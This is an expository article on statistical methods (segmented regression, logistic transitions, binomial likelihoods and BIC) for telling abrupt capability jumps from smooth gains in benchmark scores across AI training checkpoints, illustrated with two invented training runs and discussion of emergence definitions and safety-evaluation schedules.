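# Telling Sudden Capability Jumps from Smooth Gains in AI Training with Segmented Regression, Logistic Transitions and BIC

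## Checkpoints, benchmark curves and what counts as a jump

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It acquires its abilities during training, a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, to improve its predictions. Engineers save copies of the weights along the way. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model that can be tested. The test scores of successive checkpoints form a curve. Some curves stay flat for most of training and then climb within a short stretch.

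A standard way to test whether such a curve contains an abrupt change is to fit competing shapes to its points: straight segments that meet at an estimated breakpoint, a step from one level to another, or an S-shaped logistic curve. Statisticians then choose among these with a criterion such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which weighs closeness of fit against the number of parameters. Researchers already use parts of this procedure on training curves, but no published study appears to have applied all of it to benchmark scores across the checkpoints of one run.

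### The quantities on the axes

Most of a model's training is pretraining, in which developers feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Shorter stages of refinement follow. Researchers measure progress through a training run in steps (updates of the model's weights) or in tokens (word fragments processed).

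Checkpoints are seldom evenly spaced. The Pythia models, a public family built for this kind of research, each come with 154 checkpoints: one at the start, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), a study of how a model learns grammar, used checkpoints at steps 100, 350, 1,250 and so on up to 30,800, which are close together early in training and far apart late in training.

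A second kind of curve compares finished models of different sizes, with training scale on the horizontal axis. Scale has three main components: the number of parameters, the amount of training data, and compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic operations that chips perform. Curves over scale tend to have few points. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo examined the GPT-3 family in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, OpenAI offered four sizes for outside testing, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest model was about 26 times the size of the second largest, and there was no model between them to test.

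The vertical axis shows a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the percentage of right answers. It has a floor, the score expected from guessing (25% with four options, close to zero when the model must write out the answer), and a ceiling at 100%.

Pretraining loss instead measures how badly the model predicts held-out text. It is the average of $-\log p$ over all tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect model would have a loss of zero. Loss usually falls so regularly with scale that researchers describe it with simple formulas called scaling laws, whereas scores on individual benchmarks are much less regular. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and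 colleagues, 2022) notes that some scaling laws hold across more than seven orders of magnitude.

### Why the shape matters

If capabilities improve smoothly, forecasters can extend the curve. They can use ten checkpoints on a steady climb to estimate the eleventh, or a trend among small models to estimate the performance of a large one that hasn't been trained yet. An abrupt change makes these estimates unreliable because the scores before it may give no indication of what comes after. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that if a little more training can bring a new capability, safety tests on intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance about the final model.

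Evaluators also have to decide when to test. Thorough testing for dangerous abilities is expensive, so companies do it at intervals, and a jump can fall between two tests. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' published rules and shows how much the intervals vary. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better training methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and prompting. Naver aims for quarterly evaluations, and earlier ones if performance has grown sixfold. Microsoft checks its models during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers carry out lighter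 evaluations at trigger points that they may define by time, compute or stage of development. All these schedules work best if abilities grow only a little between tests.

### A step, a kink and a steep climb

People call a curve "sudden" when it has any of three quite different shapes.

A *step* is a change of level at one point, with no values in between. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, collected many clear examples from the history of technology in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of 38 trends. In 1858, for example, the first transatlantic telegraph cable raised the speed of sending a short message across the ocean by about as much as 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have.

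A *kink* is a change of slope at one point, with no change of level. For example, the land speed record rose by about 1.8 miles per hour each year before jet-propelled cars and by about 164 afterwards, but no single record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole series.

A *steep but smooth rise* passes through every intermediate value, only quickly. Benchmarks produce this shape even when nothing unusual happens to the model, because scores have a floor and a ceiling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many models and tests on one common scale, uses the formula

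$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha(C - D)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ the difficulty of the benchmark, and $\alpha$ a number that sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. If $C$ grows at a constant pace, the score still traces an S: almost flat, then steep, then almost flat again. It goes from 10% to 90% while $C$ increases by $4.4/\alpha$, so a benchmark with a large $\alpha$ turns steady progress into a near-vertical climb.

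A step, a kink and a steep smooth rise lead to different forecasts. Progress may continue at the old rate from a higher level after a step, whereas the old rate no longer holds after a kink. There is some warning before a steep smooth rise if someone measures often enough to catch its start.

### One run at five checkpoints and at fifty

Two invented training runs, A and B, are each 50,000 steps long. Their scores are percentages on a benchmark where guessing scores zero. Both runs gain 0.2 points every 1,000 steps, except between steps 20,000 and 30,000.

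| Training step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | **2.0** | **2.0** |
| **20,000** | **4.0** | **4.0** |
| 21,000 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 22,000 | 10.0 | 4.4 |
| 23,000 | 19.0 | 4.6 |
| 24,000 | 31.0 | 4.8 |
| 25,000 | 44.0 | 5.0 |
| 26,000 | 57.0 | 83.2 |
| 27,000 | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| 28,000 | 78.0 | 83.6 |
| 29,000 | 82.0 | 83.8 |
| **30,000** | **84.0** | **84.0** |
| **40,000** | **86.0** | **86.0** |
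| **50,000** | **88.0** | **88.0** |

An analyst with a checkpoint every 10,000 steps has only the bold rows. Those five numbers are identical for both runs and look like a step on a plot. With fifty checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps, run A looks like a slope. It climbs through ten intervals, gains at most 13 points in any of them, and covers the middle 80% of its rise in about 5,600 steps. Run B still looks like a step because it gains 78.2 points in a single interval, between steps 25,000 and 26,000. A step in checkpoint data always means a change narrower than the checkpoint spacing, and this interval contains a thousand weight updates, so copies saved every ten updates might have shown a slope in run B as well.

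The same table shows how an evaluation can come late. In a run that processes the same amount of data at every step, compute grows in proportion to steps. Suppose an evaluator tests run A at step 10,000 and again after compute has quadrupled, at step 40,000. Between the two tests, the score rises from 2 to 86.

### Working definitions

The most widely used definition of an emergent ability, from Wei and colleagues, is one that large models have, small models lack, and extrapolation from the small models could not have predicted. On a plot, performance stays near chance up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above it. Their first example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, in the model with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA jumped at about $10^{23}$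 FLOPs and 68 billion parameters.

The model size at which an ability appears can vary from one model to another. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance while two older models more than twice its size did not.

The same definition works for checkpoints if training steps replace scale. In both invented runs, a forecaster at step 20,000 who draws a line through the scores so far expects 6 at step 30,000. The actual score is 84, so the ability counts as emergent in both. But that result depends on when the forecast is made. At step 23,000 in run A, the last three gains were 2, 4 and 9 points, roughly doubling each time. Continuing that pattern would predict about 37 at the next checkpoint, where the actual score is 31. In run B, the gains show no such growth at any checkpoint before the change.

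**Breakthroughness.** BIG-bench is a collection of 204 tasks that some 450 researchers assembled to test language models. As Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* recounts, performance on most of them grew smoothly with model size, while on others it stayed near zero and then leapt. The BIG-bench researchers devised a numerical score for the leaps. Schaeffer and colleagues print the formula under the name "emergence score". For scores $y_1, \dots, y_n$ in order of scale,

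$$\frac{\operatorname{sign}(\arg\max_i y_i - \arg\min_i y_i)\,(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}\{(y_i - y_{i-1})^2\}}}.$$

The numerator is the range of the scores, positive if the best score comes after the worst. The denominator is the size of a typical change between adjacent scores. A large value means that the total rise is much larger than a typical change, so most of the rise must happen in a few intervals.

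On the five bold rows, the range is 86 points and the changes are 2, 80, 2 and 2. Dividing the range by the median change of 2 gives 43. With fifty checkpoints, the range is 87.8 and the median change is 0.2, which gives 439. The value rose tenfold because the intervals became shorter, even though run A looks far gentler at that spacing. A straight climb scores $n-1$, which is 4 with five checkpoints and 49 with fifty, so values from runs with different numbers of checkpoints are not comparable. A more serious problem is that runs A and B both score 439, because the median change is the same whether the 80 points came in one interval or ten. Noise can also hide a jump. If every score carries random scatter with a standard deviation of two points, run A and a straight line of the same height both score roughly 40. Schaeffer and colleagues treat a high value only as a suggestion of emergence,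 and they checked it against a list that a researcher had annotated by hand.

**The sharpest bend.** Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, needed to date abrupt changes inside the training of a language model. They choose a window $\Delta$ and look for the point $t$ at which the gain over the next $\Delta$ steps most exceeds the gain over the last $\Delta$:

$$\operatorname{break}(f, \Delta) = \arg\max_t \,\big[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)\big] - \big[f(t) - f(t-\Delta)\big].$$

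This approximates the moment of greatest acceleration. Where no checkpoint exists at the required distance, they fill in a value from its neighbours.

With fifty checkpoints and a window of 1,000 steps, the formula places the break in run A at step 22,000, where the gain rises from 4 points to 9. A 5,000-step window gives the same result, but a 10,000-step window moves the break back to step 20,000. Short windows are also more sensitive to noise. The same two-point scatter gives the bracketed difference a standard deviation of 4.9 points, which is about as large as run A's 5-point signal with the 1,000-step window but much smaller than its signal of about 52 points with the 5,000-step window. A more basic limit is that the formula always returns a break, because even a gentle curve has a point of greatest acceleration. Chen and colleagues can therefore use it to locate a breakthrough, but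 they need other evidence that one occurred.

Fitted segments serve a similar purpose. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits three connected straight lines to a training curve, one each for the initial stagnation, the abrupt improvement and the plateau, and takes the first joint as the emergence point. On run A, that joint falls between steps 21,000 and 22,000. Here too, the researchers looked at the curves and chose the number of segments before fitting them, then used the fit to locate the emergence point.

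**First crossing of a threshold.** An analyst can also set a passing mark and record the first checkpoint that reaches it. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for individual prompts on Pythia in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. A checkpoint passes if it ranks the correct token as most likely, and they date emergence to the midpoint between the first passing checkpoint and the one before it. They assumed that a model does not fail after it has passed, so they could use binary search instead of testing all 154 checkpoints, and they confirmed this assumption on their data.

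With a threshold of 50%, the five bold rows put the crossing at step 25,000 ± 5,000. Fifty checkpoints put it at 25,500 ± 500 for both runs A and B. The method is simple and improves steadily with finer spacing, but a crossing is not evidence of a sudden jump, because a straight line from 0 to 100% also crosses 50%. Baherwani and colleagues therefore also plotted the probability the model gave the correct token, which stayed very small and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. On a noisy benchmark, the score may cross the threshold several times, and the first crossing will tend to come too early.

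AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the previous rate. It divides the latest gain by that rate, then subtracts the time that passed. In its worked example, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress but took 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and those of 100 years or more large. It also calls a discontinuity "robust" when it judges, subjectively, that the new point clearly departs from a well-formed trend.

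In the invented runs, training steps replace years. On the bold rows, the past rate is 0.2 points per 1,000 steps, so the 80-point gain equals 400,000 steps of training at that rate. It took 10,000 steps, which leaves a discontinuity of 390,000 steps, almost eight times the length of the run. With fifty checkpoints, the discontinuity in run B is again 390,000 steps. In run A, the largest single discontinuity falls to 64,000 steps if the analyst keeps using the old rate. If the analyst decides by step 24,000 that a new, faster trend has begun, the next gain of 13 points is hardly a discontinuity, because it follows a gain of 12.

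### Size, speed and surprise

| Measure | 5 checkpoints, either run | 50 checkpoints, run A | 50 checkpoints, run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues: points above the forecast at step 30,000, made at step 20,000 | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| BIG-bench breakthroughness | 43 | 439 | 439 |
| Chen and colleagues: break point at the shortest window, and the change in gain there | step 20,000; 78 points | step 22,000; 5 points | step 25,000; 78 points |
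| Midpoint of the 50% crossing | step 25,000 | step 25,500 | step 25,500 |
| AI Impacts: largest discontinuity | 390,000 steps | 64,000 steps | 390,000 steps |

Run A and run B differ only in how fast the change happened. Breakthroughness doesn't capture that difference because it measures how large the rise was relative to the usual change. The threshold crossing gives only a date. Only the sharpness of the bend and the AI Impacts figure can distinguish the runs, and neither can do so with five checkpoints.

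Surprise is a separate matter because it depends on what the forecaster expected. AI Impacts found that the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time in tonnage if one expects ships to grow exponentially, but only 11 years ahead if one expects hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises. A steep climb on a benchmark likewise wouldn't surprise someone who expected an S-curve and knew roughly when it would start. A slow kink in the trend can make a forecast badly wrong even if no single score looks odd.

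Much of the argument over emergent abilities mixes these up, and researchers disagree even about what a single definition means. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) interpret Wei and colleagues' definition in terms of unpredictability and magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues interpret it in terms of unpredictability and sharpness, and argue that many reported jumps come from the scoring rule. Chen and colleagues use "breakthrough", "break", "emergence" and "phase transition" as synonyms.

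Berti and colleagues side with the complexity researchers Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who reserve "emergence" for cases where a network has reorganised itself so that a new and simpler description explains its behaviour. By that standard, an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. This is a sound objection to using the word for abrupt curves, and it means that scores alone cannot show whether emergence has occurred. Forecasters and evaluators still need to know how quickly the scores moved, whatever the cause.

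Speed is the part that statistics can address directly. Let $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_n$ be the training steps of $n$ checkpoints and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ their benchmark scores, and suppose that

$$y_i = f(t_i) + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $f$ is the curve that the model would trace if measurement were perfect and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise, such as the luck of which questions the benchmark happens to contain. One family of candidates for $f$ bends gradually everywhere. The other contains a step or a kink at some unknown point $\tau$. A curve with a free breakpoint can nearly always pass closer to the data than one without, so closeness alone cannot settle the matter. The question is whether, given noisy scores at $n$ checkpoints, a curve with an abrupt change explains them better than a smooth one by more than its extra freedom would achieve by chance.

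## The candidate curves and how they are fitted

Six formulas for the curve $f$ cover the shapes described so far. In the table, $H(x)$ is a switch that equals 0 up to $x=0$ and 1 beyond it, and $(x)_+$ equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The logistic weight

$$G(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-m)/s}}$$

climbs from 0 to 1 around a midpoint $m$, at a pace set by the scale $s$. The last column gives the smallest total squared error that each formula can reach on the five widely spaced checkpoints of the invented runs, where the scores are 2, 4, 84, 86 and 88.

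| Curve | $f(t)$ | Parameters | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a+bt$ | 2 | 1,825 |
| Step | $a+d\,H(t-\tau)$ | 3 | 10 |
| Continuous segmented line | $a+bt+c\,(t-\tau)_+$ | 4 | 1,014 |
| Four-parameter logistic | $L+(U-L)\,G(t)$ | 4 | 2 |
| Segmented line with a step | $a+bt+[d+c(t-\tau)]\,H(t-\tau)$ | 5 | 0 |
| Two lines joined by a logistic weight | $[1-G(t)](a_1+b_1t)+G(t)(a_2+b_2t)$ | 6 | more parameters than points |

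The counts cover the shape of the curve only. An estimated noise level adds the same number to every row.

The continuous segmented line fits poorly because it cannot jump. Its best fit is a steep line through the first three scores, with the kink near step 33,000, well after the rise. The segmented line with a step passes through all five scores exactly, as expected of a curve with five parameters, so it leaves no scatter from which to estimate the noise. Each extra kink adds two parameters, one for its position and one for the new slope. The three connected segments that researchers fitted to the emergence of induction heads therefore use six parameters.

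### From a smooth join to a clean break

The joined curve contains the others as special or limiting cases. As $s$ shrinks towards zero with the two lines fixed, the weight $G$ approaches the switch $H$, so the curve follows the first line up to $m$ and the second line after it, with a jump of $(a_2-a_1)+(b_2-b_1)m$ at $m$. If the lines cross at $m$, the jump is zero and only a kink remains. If both lines are flat, the joined curve is the four-parameter logistic, and its limit is a plain step.

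When $s$ is large, $G$ changes little over the run. In a run of 50,000 steps with the midpoint in the middle and $s$ = 100,000, $G$ moves only from 0.44 to 0.56, so the curve stays close to the average of the two lines, which is itself a straight line. If the lines also spread apart as $s$ grows, the curve can be a gentle parabola instead. A very large fitted $s$ therefore means that the curve has at most a mild bend in the observed range.

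Because of these limits, the joined curve can approximate any segmented line with a step as closely as one likes, so the abrupt curve can never fit the data better. At best it fits equally well with one parameter fewer, so BIC can favor a jump only through its penalty on the joined curve's extra parameter.

The idea comes from Bacon and Watts, who proposed a smooth passage between two linear regimes in *Estimating the Transition between Two Intersecting Straight Lines* (1971). Ferreira and Zocchi (2020), in *A family of smooth piecewise-linear models with probabilistic interpretations*, write their best-known version as

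$$f(t)=\theta_0+\theta_1(t-\tau)+\theta_2(t-\tau)\tanh\!\left(\frac{t-\tau}{\gamma}\right).$$

Since $\tanh(x/\gamma)=2G-1$ when $s=\gamma/2$ and $m=\tau$, this is the joined curve with the lines forced to meet at the midpoint. It has five parameters and describes a gradual change in slope with no change in level.

The formula has a known flaw, which Ferreira and Zocchi call a bulge. The smoothed curve passes through the point where the lines cross, so it has to go outside the corner to turn smoothly. If a score is flat at the guessing floor and then climbs by $\beta$ points per step, the fitted curve dips as much as $0.28\,\beta s$ below the floor before it rises. On a benchmark where guessing scores zero, the curve predicts negative scores. Replacing $(t-\tau)_+$ in the segmented line with $s\ln(1+e^{(t-\tau)/s})$ avoids the dip, because the slope then moves steadily from one value to the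 other.

Economists call the same construction smooth-transition regression. *Smooth Transition Regression*, a chapter in the EViews software manual, traces the method's popularity to Teräsvirta's 1994 work and describes it as a gradual version of threshold regression, which switches regimes abruptly. Applications range from macroeconomic series to counts of Canadian lynx.

The meaning of the fitted $s$ is less settled. An R user asked on a mailing list how to use the Bacon–Watts curve to find where the transition starts and ends. Muggeo (2009, *gradually switching regression*) replied that the curve is meant to estimate the breakpoint, that the start and end are not parameters, and that the transition is "a trick to estimate the model".

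This is half right. The abstract by Bacon and Watts gives the transition a larger role by describing a transition parameter and a Bayesian procedure for judging which of its values are plausible. But a logistic weight never reaches 0 or 1, so the transition has no start or end, and an analyst has to measure its length by a convention such as the 10%-to-90% width. If the smooth curve was chosen only to make the computation easier, its fitted $s$ is weak evidence about how long a change took.

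The bent cable, also in the survey by Ferreira and Zocchi, gives the transition a definite start and end. It replaces the corner with a piece of parabola, $(t-\tau+\zeta)^2/(4\zeta)$, between $\tau-\zeta$ and $\tau+\zeta$, and leaves the lines straight outside that interval. The half-width $\zeta$ is fitted like the other parameters.

Ferreira and Zocchi also interpret these curves probabilistically. Suppose the switch from one line to the other is abrupt but happens at a random point. If the switching points follow a logistic distribution, the average is exactly the joined curve. Averaging connected broken lines whose kinks are spread evenly over an interval gives the bent cable instead. A smooth fitted curve is therefore compatible with many abrupt changes at different times. This matters for benchmark scores because they average over many questions.

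### The probability of a benchmark score

Suppose checkpoint $i$ answers $k_i$ of $N$ questions correctly, and the curve implies a probability $p_i$ of a right answer. If the questions are independent, the count follows a binomial distribution, and the log-likelihood of the whole curve is

$$\ln \mathcal{L}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ln\binom{N}{k_i}+k_i\ln p_i+(N-k_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right].$$

Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters that make this sum as large as possible.

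*Seer* (Kadie, 1995), a doctoral thesis on predicting the accuracy of early learning programs, uses this approach and gives a small example. A candidate curve predicts accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% after 100, 150 and 200 training examples. The program is tested on two questions at each size, and it gets one right and one wrong at the first two sizes and both right at the last. The likelihood is $0.7\times0.3\times0.2\times0.8\times0.9\times0.9\approx0.027$, and its natural logarithm is $-3.60$. A curve with a higher likelihood would explain the six answers better.

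A straight line will eventually predict more than 100% or less than zero, where the formula breaks down. The usual remedy is to put the line inside an S-curve:

$$p(t)=g+(u-g)\,\sigma(\eta(t)).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function defined earlier, $g$ is the guessing floor, and $u$ is the ceiling, which may be below 1 if the answer key contains errors. Any of the six formulas can serve as $\eta$, the inner scale, and a straight-line $\eta$ gives a logistic curve in $t$. The change of scale preserves steps and kinks but bends straight lines, so the analyst must decide on which scale progress should be straight.

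*segmented* (Muggeo, 2008), which introduces an R package for broken-line regression, includes a worked medical example of this kind. The data are counts of births with Down's syndrome and of all births, for mothers of 30 different ages. A binomial fit with one kink on the link scale puts the breakpoint at 31.1 years, with a standard error of 0.7. The slope before the breakpoint is indistinguishable from zero. Fixing that slope at zero moves the breakpoint to 31.5 years and reduces the standard error to 0.55. A benchmark analyst can apply the same constraint when the early checkpoints score at chance level.

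The binomial formula accounts for the luck of individual answers. Checkpoints also vary for other reasons, such as the last few batches of training data, so scores may scatter more widely than the formula allows. A simple correction adds a variance $\omega^2$ that does not depend on the number of questions:

$$\operatorname{Var}(k_i/N)=\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{N}+\omega^2.$$

With 1,000 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, the first term alone gives a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If checkpoints vary by another 2 points, the total is 2.6, and adding questions cannot bring it below 2. The beta-binomial distribution does much the same in a full likelihood by letting $p_i$ vary around the curve, which adds one parameter. But a badly chosen curve also leaves large residuals, and the fit then treats them as extra variance, so a real jump can be counted as noise.

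Reusing questions also makes the scores depend on one another. Kadie tested programs at many training sizes on the same examples and warned that the results were not mutually independent, which ruled out good confidence intervals. Checkpoints of one run nearly always answer the same questions too. An unusually hard set of questions lowers all the scores together, which barely changes the shape of the curve. But neighbouring checkpoints also tend to get the same questions right by luck, so fifty such scores contain less information than fifty independent ones.

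**When least squares will do.** Ordinary least squares minimises the residual sum of squares (RSS), the total squared distance between scores and curve. This is the same as maximum likelihood if the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with one constant variance. In that case, with the variance estimated from the residuals,

$$-2\ln\mathcal{L}=n\ln(\mathrm{RSS}/n)+n(1+\ln 2\pi).$$

Kadie objected to fitting learning curves by least squares because it treats a score of 50% where the curve predicts 30% as no more surprising than a score of 79% where the curve predicts 99%. With 1,000 questions, the binomial standard deviation is 0.4 percentage points at an accuracy of 2% and 1.6 points at 50%. Least squares therefore gives too little weight to small gains just above the floor, where a gradual rise would first show.

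The objection matters less when $\omega$ dominates. With $\omega$ at 2 points, the two standard deviations become 2.0 and 2.6, and treating them as constant is a fair approximation. Least squares is thus a reasonable substitute on a benchmark with many questions, away from the floor and ceiling, or wherever variation between checkpoints exceeds the chance variation in the answers. On a benchmark of 30 questions with scores near zero, the analyst should use the counts.

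### Searching for the best fit

Once the breakpoint is fixed, least squares gives an exact solution for the straight-line parts of every curve. The parameters $\tau$, $m$ and $s$ are harder to fit. The most transparent method is a grid search, which tries many values for them and solves for the remaining parameters each time.

Moving a step's location $\tau$ within the gap between two checkpoints doesn't change the fit, so the search only needs to try one value per gap. For each gap, the best levels are the average score before it and the average score after it. The four gaps in the five-checkpoint example give squared errors of 5,051, 10, 4,378 and 6,728, so the search picks the second gap, between steps 20,000 and 30,000. A kink needs a finer grid because its exact position within a gap affects the fit.

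The joined curve needs a grid in two directions:

1. Choose a midpoint $m$ and a scale $s$, and compute $G$ at every checkpoint.
2. With those weights fixed, find the best $a_1$, $b_1$, $a_2$ and $b_2$ by ordinary least squares.
3. Record the squared error, and repeat for every pair of $m$ and $s$.
4. Take the best pair and search again on a finer grid around it.

With a binomial likelihood, the second step becomes a short numerical optimisation and the rest is unchanged.

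Muggeo notes that grid searches become slow with several breakpoints or large datasets, and that they can make the other estimates look too certain, because standard errors calculated at a fixed breakpoint do not include the uncertainty about its position. Speed hardly matters for a benchmark curve, since fifty checkpoints have 49 gaps and 1,176 pairs of gaps, which a laptop can search in moments. Understated uncertainty is a problem whenever someone reports a slope or a jump with an error bar.

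The alternative in Muggeo's package estimates the breakpoint together with the slopes. It starts from a guess $\tilde\tau$ and uses the approximation

$$c\,(t-\tau)_+\approx c\,(t-\tilde\tau)_+-\gamma\,H(t-\tilde\tau),\qquad \gamma=c\,(\tau-\tilde\tau).$$

The right-hand side is linear in $c$ and $\gamma$, so ordinary regression can estimate both. The new guess is $\tilde\tau+\hat\gamma/\hat c$, and the procedure repeats until the guess stops changing. Each iteration fits separate lines to the left and right of the current guess, then moves the breakpoint to where they cross.

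For example, suppose the scores at times 0 to 6 are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the true kink is at 3, and the first guess is 4. The left-hand line has slope 0.2 and reaches 0.6 at time 4, while the right-hand line has slope 1 and equals 1 there. So $\hat\gamma=-0.4$ and $\hat c=0.8$, and the guess moves to 3.5. The next round moves it to 3, where the lines meet.

If the lines still don't meet when the procedure finishes, Muggeo advises doubting the broken-line shape. This warning is useful for benchmark curves because a step would produce a persistent gap. In run B, the lines before and after the jump are parallel, so they never cross and the update has no solution. The package has since added a separate routine for such cases. R-universe's *segmented*, the listing for version 2.2-2, covers both broken lines and "stepmented" effects, which are constant between jumps.

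Neither the iterative method nor a general-purpose optimiser is guaranteed to find the best fit, because the likelihood can have several peaks and a search from one starting point may stop at a lower one. Muggeo recommends starting from different guesses and comparing the results, and notes that the starting guess matters less when the break is clear. In the package's plant growth example, the procedure never converged and kept alternating between two nearly equal fits.

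A good starting point shortens the full search but does not replace it. *Estimation, inference and model selection for jump regression models* (2026) reports results from 10,000 simulated datasets, each with 20 to 2,000 points and one or more jumps. A quick preliminary algorithm found 54% of the breakpoints in the maximum-likelihood solution, but found the complete solution only 23% of the time. Starting the full optimisation from the preliminary answer cut computing time by 66%.

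### Why the transition scale is hard to estimate

How much a checkpoint contributes to the estimate of $s$ depends on how far the curve moves there when $s$ changes. For the logistic weight,

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial s}=-\frac{t-m}{s^2}\,G(1-G).$$

The curve's derivative with respect to $s$ is zero at the midpoint, where the curve is halfway up whatever the value of $s$, and close to zero far from the midpoint, where $G$ is nearly 0 or 1. It is largest in magnitude about $1.5s$ on either side of the midpoint. If no checkpoint falls near either of those points, the scores contain almost no information about $s$.

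Run B illustrates this with fifty checkpoints. Suppose the outer lines are known exactly, the midpoint is at step 25,500 and each score has random scatter with a standard deviation of two points. A scale of 100 steps puts the curve half a point away from the two nearest scores, which is too little to detect under that much scatter. The usual 95% cut-off falls at a scale of about 150 steps, or a transition width of roughly 670. The data can therefore rule out wider transitions, but they are compatible with any width from 670 steps down to zero. With a checkpoint every 10,000 steps, the limit is ten times higher, at about 6,700 steps, which is wider than run A's gradual climb of 5,600.

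An optimiser will still return a value for $s$ when no checkpoint lies inside the transition. On the five widely spaced checkpoints, the best four-parameter logistic has a scale of about 1,400 steps, which gives a width of about 6,200. This estimate comes from the slow drift on either side of the jump. Because the logistic has flat ends, it can fit the rise from 2 to 4 before the jump only as the foot of the S, and it fits the slightly low score of 84 as part of the shoulder. The estimated width happens to be close for run A but is more than six times too wide for run B. An analyst should therefore plot the best attainable likelihood against $s$ and check whether it has a peak or stays flat down to $s = 0$.

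### Curves that fit equally well

Even with checkpoints inside the transition, several shapes may fit about equally well. Run A has nine scores strictly between steps 20,000 and 30,000. With the outer lines held at their true values, the best logistic join has a scale of 1,270 steps and leaves a total squared error of 21. Three connected straight segments, with kinks near steps 21,600 and 28,400, leave an error of 17. Both curves have six parameters when everything is free. If each score had two points of random scatter, the difference in error would amount to less than one unit of $-2\ln\mathcal{L}$. The scatter would typically shift the comparison by about eight units in either direction, so chance would decide which curve fit better.

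*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes the same comparison on real data. It models the link between capability and score with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, and compares this with a clipped line, which is straight between 0% and 100% and has a kink at each end. The clipped line explains slightly more of the variation ($R^2$ of 0.868 against 0.864), but the sigmoid's BIC is better by 18.2 units. Taken at face value, that difference means the data are about 9,000 times more probable under the sigmoid.

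The two verdicts seem to rest on different calculations. Both models have 253 parameters, so the penalty cancels and the difference of 18.2 comes entirely from the likelihood. The published criteria match the Gaussian least-squares formula, without its constants, applied to all 1,324 scores. If that is how they were calculated, the typical errors on the data used for fitting are 7.12 points for the sigmoid and 7.17 for the clipped line. The $R^2$ and mean squared error appear to come from cross-validation, in which the researchers predicted scores left out of the fit. On those scores the clipped line does better, with a typical error of about 9.7 points, compared with 9.9 for the sigmoid.

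So a difference of a twentieth of a point, multiplied over 1,324 scores, becomes odds of thousands to one, but only if the scores are independent and equally noisy. There is reason to doubt both assumptions, because the scores come from 38 very different benchmarks and each model contributes several scores. The fitting procedure also adds a penalty on large parameter values, so neither result is strictly a maximum-likelihood fit. The cross-validated result is the safer guide, and it supports the paper's conclusion that the two perform about equally well. The models' positions on the horizontal axis were also estimates, so they could be adjusted to fit each curve, which is not possible with checkpoints because their training steps are known exactly.

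Smooth curves are just as hard to tell from one another. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) tracks AI agents that work for at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks. Its horizontal axis is working time, not training, but the fitting problem is the same. Averaged over tasks, the best score so far follows

$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^\beta},$$

which is a logistic curve in the logarithm of time. The typical errors of four S-curves with three parameters each are almost identical:

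| Curve | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| Logistic in log time | 0.390 |
| Normal distribution in log time | 0.398 |
| Gompertz in log time | 0.402 |
| Weibull in ordinary time | 0.404 |
| Straight line in log time (two parameters) | 0.717 |

The researchers acknowledge that fit cannot settle the choice among the S-curves, and they prefer the logistic because of a proposed mechanism. If the solved parts of a task help solve the rest, the rate of progress should be proportional to the product of the solved and unsolved fractions, which gives a logistic curve. The argument is plausible but depends on strong assumptions, including that tasks have similar midpoints and speeds. The very high $R^2$ of 0.998 is also somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because a best-so-far score can never fall and an average over 134 tasks is smooth almost by construction, even though *EdgeBench* shows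 single tasks with long plateaus and abrupt breakthroughs.

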